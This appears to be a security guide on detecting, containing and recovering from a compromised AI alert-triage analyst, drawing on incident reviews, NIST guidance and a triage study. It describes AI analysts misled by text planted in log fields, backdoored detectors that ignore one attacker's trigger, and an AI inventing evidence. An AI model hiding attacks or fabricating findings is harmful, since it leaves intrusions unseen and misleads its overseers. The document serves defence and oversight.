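Decoys revealed an intrusion at the software company Grafana Labs in April 2025. The company's *Canary tokens* (2025) explains that an attacker copied secrets from its code-building system, among them decoy access keys for Amazon's cloud. When the attacker used a program called TruffleHog to test which keys worked, a decoy key set off an immediate alert, and the company contained the intrusion within minutes. Because it had put different decoys in different places, it could also tell where the attacker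 had got in.

A year later, Grafana Labs learned of another intrusion from a ransom demand. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how the company replaced the credentials exposed in an attack on 11 May but overlooked one. An intruder used it to copy all of the company's code repositories, starting on the afternoon of 14 May. The security team learned of the ransom demand almost two days later. The company's timeline mentions no alert from a decoy, and an intruder who already has a working credential has little reason to try others.

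A decoy's value therefore depends on how widely the intruder searches. Suppose an intruder finds 20 stored passwords, two of them decoys. If the intruder tries three at random, the chance of trying at least one decoy is about 28%. If the intruder tries all 20, as automated tools often do, the chance is 100%.

Attackers can also learn to recognise decoys. Grafana Labs paid for its decoy keys partly because TruffleHog could identify free ones without testing them. *PHANTOM* (2026) presents a way to write decoys that match an organisation's real files. It estimates that scanners would flag 13% of these decoys, compared with 39.1% of those made from templates.

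After trials with 121 organisations, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that poorly configured decoys can give a false sense of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the NCSC also found it hard to measure how well decoys work, so the trials don't provide a detection rate to compare with those of other checks.

With an AI analyst, the route of a decoy's alert matters most. If the alert goes through the usual queue, the agent that closed the clerk's case could close this one too. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that attackers can write to some decoys, so anything the AI reads from them may contain planted text. A decoy should therefore alert a person directly, through a channel that the AI defence can't edit or delay. The team also needs to trigger some decoys itself from time to time, because a decoy whose monitoring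 has failed sends no alerts, and neither does one that nobody has touched.

### Keeping records that reveal tampering

Reviewers who start from the raw records need to know that nobody has changed them. In the 2025 Grafana intrusion, the attacker deleted the copied project, the proposed changes and the records of automated jobs to hide what had happened. Grafana could still investigate, partly because it had access logs stored elsewhere.

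A tamper-evident log links its entries so that later changes show. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is a public hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. If an intruder alters or deletes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 501. An intruder who controls the log could recalculate every later hash, so the team has to keep a copy of a recent hash somewhere the intruder can't reach. Comparing that copy with the corresponding hash in the log then reveals the change.

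A hash chain protects entries only after the software has written them. If an intruder stops the laptop from recording a login, or feeds it a false one, the chain will still be intact. Grafana's case shows why a team needs records outside an attacker's reach, but it didn't test hash chains.

The same log can record what an AI analyst read, what its searches returned and what it concluded. A program could then check each write-up for invented evidence. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, for example, the AI companion made up a web address that looked plausible because it matched a pattern in the alert. This check could have caught it because the address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result.

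### Watching how often alerts are closed

A sudden change in the number of alerts, or in the share that the AI closes, can reveal alert flooding or a broad failure. Tevet gives 3.81% as the typical share of alerts that Intezer's product escalated to people in 2024. At that rate, 100,000 alerts a month would lead to 3,810 escalations. If escalations dropped to 3,000 the next month, the team should investigate, even though it would have less work.

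A few hidden intrusions won't be noticeable in that total. Wrongly closing five alerts would reduce it from 3,810 to 3,805, but it would typically vary by about 60 a month by chance alone.

Tracking escalations in smaller groups, such as by rule, can reveal failures that are hard to see in the company-wide total. Suppose one rule about payments accounts raises 50 alerts a month, and the AI normally escalates ten of them to people. If the AI closes all 50, the company-wide total falls by only ten. But if each alert still had its usual 20% chance of escalation, the chance of seeing none escalated would be about one in 70,000. A team that watches 1,000 rules needs a threshold this strict, because a 1% chance of a false alarm for each rule every month would produce about ten false alarms a month.

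Slow changes are harder to notice. Elastic describes an AI triage system that looks up how analysts closed alerts from the same rule over the past 30 days and uses those decisions as a baseline. If an attacker gradually increases the number of wrong closures, they become part of the baseline. A team can also miss gradual changes in its own statistics. If it investigates only when the escalation rate changes by more than 10% in a month, a rate that shrinks by 8% a month would never trigger an investigation, but would drop from 3.81% to 1.4% in a year. Comparing each month with a fixed period that people have checked thoroughly would reveal the decline.

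Harmless changes can look just as dramatic. For example, companies' own use of AI tools caused the surge in alerts that The Hacker News reported. A change in the closure rate is therefore a reason to check the underlying alerts, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone has compromised the defence.

### When the defence is blind to one attacker

A compromised defence can perform normally on seeded tests. Suppose the detector has a backdoor that makes it ignore any login with a particular combination of features. The team's 30 tests don't contain that combination, so the detector still catches about 27 of them. The chance that these tests raise an alarm is 0.8%, the same as for a healthy detector. Running 3,000 such tests would measure the detector's ordinary performance more precisely but would not reveal the backdoor.

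Varying the tests helps only a little. The team can repeat an imitation attack with different accounts, times, devices and wording, and look for a version that the defence treats differently. But if the attacker's trigger is one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, a team that tries 30 of them has a 3% chance of finding it.

A high benchmark score can also hide a blind spot. The test set that Tsegai and colleagues used contained 225 attack alerts, of which 220 were for scans of a web server and only two were for an intruder gaining extra privileges. A system that missed both of those and caught everything else would score 99.1%.

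Wu's study is the closest evidence on how a running AI system behaves, though it covers a personal assistant with no attacker. Wu reviewed 15 failures and found that the system's formal checks had prevented none of them. After Wu updated the checks, they could stop 87% of the failures from recurring. Seeded tests probably also work better against known attacks than new ones, because a team can only write a test for an attack it knows about.

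People noticed about 70% of the silent failures in Wu's study by looking at the assistant's output. That figure overstates how much better people are than automated checks, because the study included only failures that the checks had at first missed. Some failures still lasted up to 60 days, and in one of them the assistant turned an error message into a report about a crisis that never happened. Someone who knew the subject could recognise that report as odd, but a false explanation of the clerk's login would be harder to spot.

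To find a selective blind spot, a team needs evidence that doesn't depend on the defence's verdict. A decoy works however the detector classifies the login, and a second sensor may not share the blind spot. Blind review of raw records can also find it, if the sample includes an affected alert. Analysts can also search the records for signs of a particular kind of attack.

### Which checks to combine

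No single check covers silence, concealment and flooding. The table shows what each one can reveal.

| Check | Silence | Concealment | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry monitor | Missing logs | No | No |
| Seeded tests, timed until a person responds | Yes | Broad failures only | Yes, as delays |
| Random review | Alerts that nobody read | Yes, but rarely if misses are few | No |
| Second sensor | Yes | Yes, unless it shares the weakness | Can help expose invented alerts |
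| Decoys that alert people directly | Yes, if the intruder uses one | Yes, if the intruder uses one | Can still get through |
| Tamper-evident logs | Deleted records | Altered records | Can help expose invented alerts |
| Closure and alert rates | Large drops | Large changes only | Yes |

A sensible minimum is a telemetry monitor, seeded tests that measure how long a person takes to respond, and decoys whose alerts bypass the AI defence. The monitor and the tests can detect when the defence goes silent. The tests also show when a flood of alerts delays the response, and the decoys give the team a chance of finding an intruder the AI is concealing. Alert and closure rates are worth tracking too, because most SOCs already have the data.

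Grafana's second intrusion suggests that decoys alone are not enough protection against concealment. For its most sensitive systems, a team should add a second sensor and a weighted random review, and give the reviewers a tamper-evident copy of the records. In the clerk's case, the AI wrongly closed three alerts. A random review of 1% of closed alerts would have had about a 3% chance of selecting at least one of the three. If all three concerned payments accounts and the team reviewed a quarter of the closed alerts on those accounts, the chance would have been about 58%.

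The checks have to run outside the system they test. If the AI defence stores the test results, calculates its own closure rate and receives the decoy alerts, an attacker who controls it can make all three look normal. A small team could run the checks from a separate account with its own administrator, and send decoy alerts and notices of missed tests straight to a phone.

An intruder who uses only the clerk's permissions, touches no decoy and looks ordinary to both sensors could still escape all these checks. The first sign may then be a problem in the company's ordinary business. If the company had checked its records against its suppliers' records every week, it could have found the unpaid invoice well before the nineteenth day.

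## What limits and recovery steps contain the damage?

By the nineteenth day, the intruder in the clerk's account had taken a payment and two more accounts. The company could have reduced the damage by limiting in advance what its AI could do alone and by rehearsing a plan for people to take over the AI's work. Such limits slow work, add expense or cause inconvenience every day, even if nobody ever attacks, so a team has to decide which are worth having.

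### Limiting what the AI can do

Narrow permissions are usually the easiest limit to impose. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends giving an AI agent only the access its task requires. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) An AI analyst needs to search logs and write up cases, but not to edit detection rules, add exclusions, switch off sensors or change its own settings. An attacker who fools an agent restricted this way gets a wrong verdict but no control over other defences. The drawback is a slower response, because an agent that can't lock an account at three in the morning has to wake someone who can.

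Narrow permissions do little against missed attacks, because an AI analyst that can't close alerts saves little work. The company can at least bar the AI from closing alerts about its most sensitive accounts.

Human approval suits actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong, such as disconnecting a server or adding an exclusion. It causes delay, and an approver who sees forty requests a night may stop reading them. A team can reduce the number of requests by letting the AI take easily undone steps without approval. Ending the clerk's session does little harm if the clerk really is travelling, so the AI can do that at once and leave longer-lasting restrictions to a person.

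Automatic locks could also be set to expire. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering how long a containment measure will last, and gives the example of an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours. If the AI's locks lasted two hours unless a person renewed them, the clerk would lose a morning's work at most to a false alert. But if nobody could be reached to renew the lock, a real intruder could wait for it to expire.

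A cap limits how many actions the software can take before a person reviews them. With a cap of ten account locks an hour, a burst of 2,000 false alerts would lock out ten people in the first hour instead of 2,000. But if an intruder has taken over 40 accounts, the software can lock only ten of them in the first hour, leaving 30 open. An attacker who knows about the cap could also use it up with false alerts first. The software should therefore call in a person as soon as it reaches the cap, and the most important accounts should have a separate allowance.

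### Second detectors, separate logs and staged updates

A second detector catches some of the attacks the first one misses, but it also raises its own false alerts. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of attacks and raise 1,000 false alerts a day, and their errors are independent. If an alert from either one opens a case, the SOC catches 99% of attacks and handles about 2,000 false alerts a day. If both must flag the same event to open a case, the SOC catches 81% of attacks and handles very few false alerts.

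A SOC can use both rules. It can open a case on one detector's alert, since a mistake there wastes a few minutes, but require alerts from two detectors before an automatic lock. The 99% figure is optimistic because real detectors tend to share weaknesses.

Raw logs are useful in a recovery only if neither the AI nor anyone who controls it can alter them. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers. Those servers need their own administrators, and the AI's account should have read-only access.

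The main cost of keeping logs is storage, and holding so much sensitive data in one place is also a risk. A company that produces 200 gigabytes of logs a day needs 18 terabytes to keep 90 days of them. Keeping only two weeks would be cheaper, but the clerk's employer would then have found on day nineteen that the records of the first login were gone.

Staged updates limit the damage from a bad release. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed 8.5 million computers. If the company had sent it to only 1% of them first and noticed the problem before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed. Staging also delays new protection for the other 99%, which matters if the update blocks an attack already under way.

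A staged rollout works against faults that appear quickly, but a model poisoned to ignore one intruder's logins would appear to work normally at every stage. Running the old version alongside the new one for a few weeks gives the team a better chance of noticing, because they can examine any alerts on which the two differ. This roughly doubles the computing power needed, and it won't expose the poisoning if the intruder stays away during those weeks.

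### Why an empty search is not evidence of safety

An AI analyst should also never close an alert just because a search found no records. The activity may be harmless, but the search may have been poor, or someone may have turned off logging.

In an October 2026 study, Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM and had GPT-4.1 triage 1,247 alerts by five different methods. Each investigation started with a single alert, and the model chose its own searches before dismissing or escalating the alert. Even the best method dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40%.

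Attack alerts were much more likely to be dismissed if the AI's searches had found nothing. The table gives the figures for three of the methods.

| How the model worked | Attack alerts dismissed when no search found records | Attack alerts dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a verdict | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| One search at a time, each guided by the last | 98.6% | 30.3% |
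| A verdict, then a review of its own work | 96.2% | 37.6% |

The models dismissed nearly all harmless alerts anyway, and an empty search changed that rate by at most 2.8 percentage points. The habit of dismissing alerts after an empty search therefore caused harm almost entirely when the attacks were real.

Finding no records gave the models almost no evidence about whether an alert was harmless. Across the five methods, they dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 18% of those alerts were attacks, the same share as in the whole test. Because the other 937 dismissals (82%) were correct, dismissing such alerts would have looked like a good habit to anyone who checked only whether most verdicts were right.

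The researchers hadn't removed any logs, so these empty results came largely from the models' choice of searches. An intruder who stops a laptop from reporting would cause more empty results. The study shows an association, and some alerts may be hard both to search for and to judge, but that doesn't justify closing those alerts.

### The AIDA method

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that makes dismissing an alert harder than escalating it. One agent plans the searches and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a separate judge decides or requests another round of searches. An ordinary program runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. AIDA can dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless explanation or has investigated thoroughly enough to justify closing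 it. A search that finds nothing and doesn't establish a harmless explanation counts as an unresolved gap.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It ran an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, whereas the other methods ran about as many before dismissing as before escalating. AIDA always found at least some records before deciding on an attack alert.

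The drawback appears to be a heavier workload, since AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to people, while the other methods sent 8.5% to 14.0%. Most of AIDA's share is due to the test, in which 18% of alerts came from the attack. Only about 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless, which is 1.2% of the 1,022 harmless alerts in the test. At the same rates, a queue of 4,400 alerts a day with 20 real ones would produce about 70 cases for people to read. A different mix of harmless alerts could easily change that figure.

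AIDA cost about 11 cents an alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest method. At 4,400 alerts a day, that is roughly $480 instead of $70.

A SOC might not need the full system. On a subset of 300 alerts, the planning agent alone and the full system each caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts. Adding the challenger and the judge cut false alarms from five to one, but the full system processed more than five times as much text. Most of the protection against missed attacks therefore seems to come from how the planning agent investigates. The experiment didn't test the rule about empty searches separately from that agent's other instructions, and 54 attack alerts are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the challenger and judge's review.

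The headline figure also reflects a narrow range of attacks, because nearly all the attack alerts came from scans of a web server. AIDA missed all three alerts about scans of other services and one of the two about an intruder gaining extra privileges, but it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second, more varied scenario. Nobody tried to manipulate the AI in either test. The researchers present AIDA as support for human analysts, with people reviewing high-impact decisions.

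Sending every alert with missing data to a person can overwhelm analysts when logs fail. If 500 laptops stop reporting, analysts have to review every alert that depends on those laptops' logs, and an attacker could break the log source to cause this. The SOC can group those alerts under a single case about the outage, mark them "unresolved", and have the AI investigate them again once the logs return.

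### What official guidance covers

No finished official guide deals specifically with a compromised AI defence. The general guide by Nelson and colleagues, SP 800-61 Revision 3, covers cybersecurity incidents of every kind. It became final on 3 April 2025 and replaced a 2012 version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of that guide among its areas for future work.

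*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives more specific advice, including steps for organisations that use AI to defend themselves. It is a preliminary draft. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's project page still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST (2026) has also published a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and countermeasures against them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

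The newer October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA concerns agents that overstep their limits without anyone telling them to. It explicitly doesn't treat prompt injection or a planted backdoor as the primary cause of these incidents. Its advice on permissions, drills and rapid shutdown still makes sense when an attacker is behind the behaviour.

Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested their plans for ransomware and stolen passwords, but few have updated them for AI incidents. This is a lawyer's impression, not a survey finding.

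### Taking over from the AI

Suppose a decoy password in the clerk's mailbox sets off an alert, and the team finds that its AI analyst closed three related cases as harmless. The team doesn't yet know whether an attacker caused these mistakes or the AI made them on its own. The steps below contain the damage in either case.

First, the team moves to a fallback for judging new alerts. This could be a set of fixed rules that rank alerts by the importance of the system involved, with people reading from the top, or another AI model that the team has already tested in that role. Without that testing, a hurried replacement might leave the team worse off than before. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five open models, the smallest Llama caught five of 54 attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but raised 31 false alarms, while Qwen3.5 9B did as well as GPT-4.1.

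NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills. A simple one is to run the security operations center without its AI analyst for a morning and count the alerts still unread at noon.

The team then cuts the AI's permissions. Megas and colleagues want containment plans to include quickly disabling a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges. The team should make this change in the sign-in service that controls the agent's accounts, because an attacker who controls the agent could make it ignore an order to stop. The team should also disable any other accounts or keys the agent can use.

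At the same time, the team has to preserve evidence. Reinstalling the system would remove the attacker's changes, but also the evidence of what they were. Megas and colleagues advise keeping the AI's logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains. The stored memory, settings and exact model version matter too. A machine loses its working memory when it shuts down, so it is better to cut its network access and leave it running until someone has copied that memory. If a supplier runs the model, the team has to ask it to save its records before they expire.

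The team should discuss the incident on a separate channel from the start, because an intruder may be reading the team's email, as CISA's red team did. A compromised AI analyst may also have access to the SOC's chat and case files, so a message there about shutting it down could reach the attacker. A paper list of phone numbers is enough to start. Strangers can imitate colleagues on an unfamiliar channel, so staff should call each other back on those numbers before acting on a request.

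The team next replaces every password, token and key that the AI held or could have read in logs or case files. The team should do this from a machine it trusts, after cutting the attacker's access, or the attacker may collect the new credentials too. Replacing all of them matters more than replacing them quickly, as Aqua found when it missed some after the first break-in at Trivy. An inventory made in advance is the best protection against missing any.

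### Finding out when it began

The team has to find out when the compromise began to know which verdicts to re-examine. If planted text caused the compromise, the team can search the raw logs for the earliest entry that contains that text. If somebody changed the AI's settings or stored memory, the protected logs should include the time of the change.

It is harder to tell when a model was poisoned, but saved versions help. Suppose the team has one version for each of the past 60 days and an alert that the current version wrongly closes. It can try that alert on the version from day 30. If that version also closes it, the fault began by day 30, and if not, it began later. Each test halves the range, so about six tests can find the day. The model's answers vary randomly, which can point the search to the wrong half, so the team should repeat each test. The method also assumes that the fault,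 once it appeared, stayed in every later version.

The compromise may have begun before the first bad verdict the team finds, so the date of that verdict is a poor starting point. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that searches only superficially for signs of an incident can underestimate it, leaving the intrusion to continue elsewhere. When the evidence is ambiguous, the earliest plausible date is safer, although every extra day adds work.

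### Working through the backlog

If the AI closed 4,000 alerts a day and the compromise lasted ten days, 40,000 closures are in doubt. A team that can examine 1,200 alerts a day would need more than 33 days to review them all. If 5% of them concern critical systems, the team could review those 2,000 in less than two days.

| Length of compromise | Closed alerts in doubt | Time to review all of them | Time for the critical 5% |
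|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 40,000 | 33 days | 1.7 days |
| 19 days | 76,000 | 63 days | 3.2 days |
| 30 days | 120,000 | 100 days | 5 days |

These times hold only if the team does nothing else. If 400 new cases a day also need attention, the team can handle only 800 old ones a day, so the ten-day backlog would take 50 days to clear and its critical part would take two and a half days. An outside incident-response company could shorten that if the organisation has arranged for one beforehand.

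Nelson and colleagues say that a team should prioritize incidents by factors such as the importance of the system and the likely effect on data, rather than by order of arrival. The same reasoning applies to old alerts. If the backlog contains ten attacks and six of them are among the 2,000 critical alerts, each critical alert is about 28 times as likely to be an attack as each of the others.

This order can also miss an intruder who enters through an unimportant machine, and the company may have labelled the clerk's account as ordinary. The team should therefore use each attack it confirms to find others. Searching the raw logs for the address behind the clerk's login could find every related alert, whatever its priority. The team should also reserve some reviews for a random sample of the remaining 38,000 alerts.

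Before any of this, the team should check the changes the AI made as well as the alerts it closed. It may have added exclusions, unlocked accounts or saved lessons to its memory. These changes will usually be far fewer than the closed alerts, and a single bad exclusion can keep hiding attacks after the AI is off. The doubtful verdicts must also stay out of the detector's training data until someone has reviewed them.

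Another AI could help sort the backlog. At AIDA's speed and price, 40,000 alerts would cost about $4,400, and ten copies working in parallel would finish in about 14 hours. If it wrongly escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts, people would have about 470 false alarms to read, which is less than half a day's work. But the backlog includes the alerts that fooled the first AI, and they may fool the second for the same reasons. Its verdicts are good enough to decide which alerts people read first, but not to confirm that an alert is harmless.

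### Restoring the system

The team should restore the AI from a version saved before the compromise began, along with that version's rules, memory and training data, because a recent backup may contain the same fault. Megas and colleagues advise testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning, and say recovery may require retraining the model or returning to a safer saved version.

An old version lacks updates covering recent attacks, so the team has to restore those too. Adding them in small groups and testing after each group makes it easier to find an update that brings the fault back. The team also has to close the route the attacker used. If text planted in the username box caused the wrong verdicts, the restored AI will still read that box and could be misled again.

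Megas and colleagues say that a team should confirm the restored system's accuracy and false-alarm rate before declaring normal operation. Seeded tests can supply part of the evidence. A system that catches only 90% of them would pass 29 in a row about 5% of the time, because:

0.9^29 ≈ 4.7%

If the tests are independent, catching 29 test attacks in a row is reasonable evidence that a system's catch rate is above 90%. This is a demanding standard, since a system that catches 95% of attacks would pass only 23% of the time. The tests should include variations on the attack that caused the trouble, because ordinary tests may not reveal a blind spot limited to certain attacks.

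Authority should then return in stages:

- **Observation:** The AI gives verdicts that have no effect, and the team compares them with its own.
- **Advice:** People see the verdicts after recording their own judgement, and they make every decision.
- **Low-risk closures:** The AI closes routine alerts, and people check a sample.
- **Automatic responses:** The AI takes easily reversible actions, within a cap.

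Each stage needs a condition for moving back as well as forward. The draft by Megas and colleagues recommends defining in advance what will trigger the rollback of an AI component. For example, if an alert the AI closed is confirmed to be a real attack, the AI could go back to only giving advice. A team that has to choose the condition after a failure will be tempted to explain the failure away, especially after weeks of reading alerts by hand.

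### Should the team switch the AI off?

Switching off a suspect AI can do more harm than leaving it on. In the example above, the AI receives 4,400 alerts a day, escalates 400 and closes 4,000. Without it, a team that can examine 1,200 a day would leave 3,200 unread. Nelson and colleagues advise considering the disruption that recovery may cause before starting it.

An option between full trust and a shutdown is to let the AI keep sorting alerts but stop it from permanently closing any or changing other systems. People read the 400 alerts it escalates and use their remaining time to examine 800 of the other 4,000, which separate software picks at random. The table compares the share of attacks that people would find on the same day with a healthy AI that escalates 90% of them and with a compromised one that hides them all. It assumes one alert per attack and reviewers who recognise every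 attack they examine.

| Arrangement | AI is healthy | AI is hiding the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps its full authority | 90% | 0% |
| AI sorts alerts, and people sample the rest | 92% | 20% |
| AI is off, and people pick alerts at random | 27% | 27% |

On these figures, a team choosing only between giving the AI full authority and shutting it down should shut it down once the team is about 70% sure it is compromised. The restricted arrangement is better than a shutdown until the team is about 90% sure. If better fixed rules let people find 60% of attacks without the AI, a shutdown would be better than full authority once the team thought there was a one-in-three chance of compromise.

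The restricted arrangement can fail in two ways. A compromised AI could escalate 1,200 false cases and leave no time for the random sample, so the team should set the sample size first. The team also needs the same 800 reviews for the backlog. For the first two or three days, it may be better to use them on the critical old alerts, but the team should then accept that it has little protection against new attacks that the AI hides.

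An attacker who can't fool a healthy AI could also try to get it shut down, either by planting text so crude that the SOC is bound to notice it or by sending an anonymous warning that the model is poisoned. If the team responds by switching the AI off, the intruder's chance of going unseen that day rises from 10% to 73%. If the team restricts the AI instead, that chance falls slightly, from 10% to 8%, so a good fallback removes most of the reason to fake an alarm.

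Restricting the AI in response to a hoax warning still does some damage, because it takes up the team's time and delays automatic responses. Repeated hoaxes could also teach people to ignore warnings about the AI, as repeated false alerts do. The team should record each hoax and investigate who caused it, because even crude planted text shows that somebody is trying to influence the system.

A full shutdown is right when the AI is doing harm and the team can't take away its permissions separately, or when there is strong evidence that an attacker controls the system itself. Even then, the team may be able to stop one agent and leave the ordinary detectors running.

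Whoever is on duty should be able to restrict the AI at any hour without anyone else's approval, since restricting it by mistake does little harm. A full shutdown should require a second person's approval and, unless harm is already under way, evidence from a source that the AI doesn't control. A shutdown should also have a set review time, perhaps four hours later, so that thousands of alerts don't go unread for a week.
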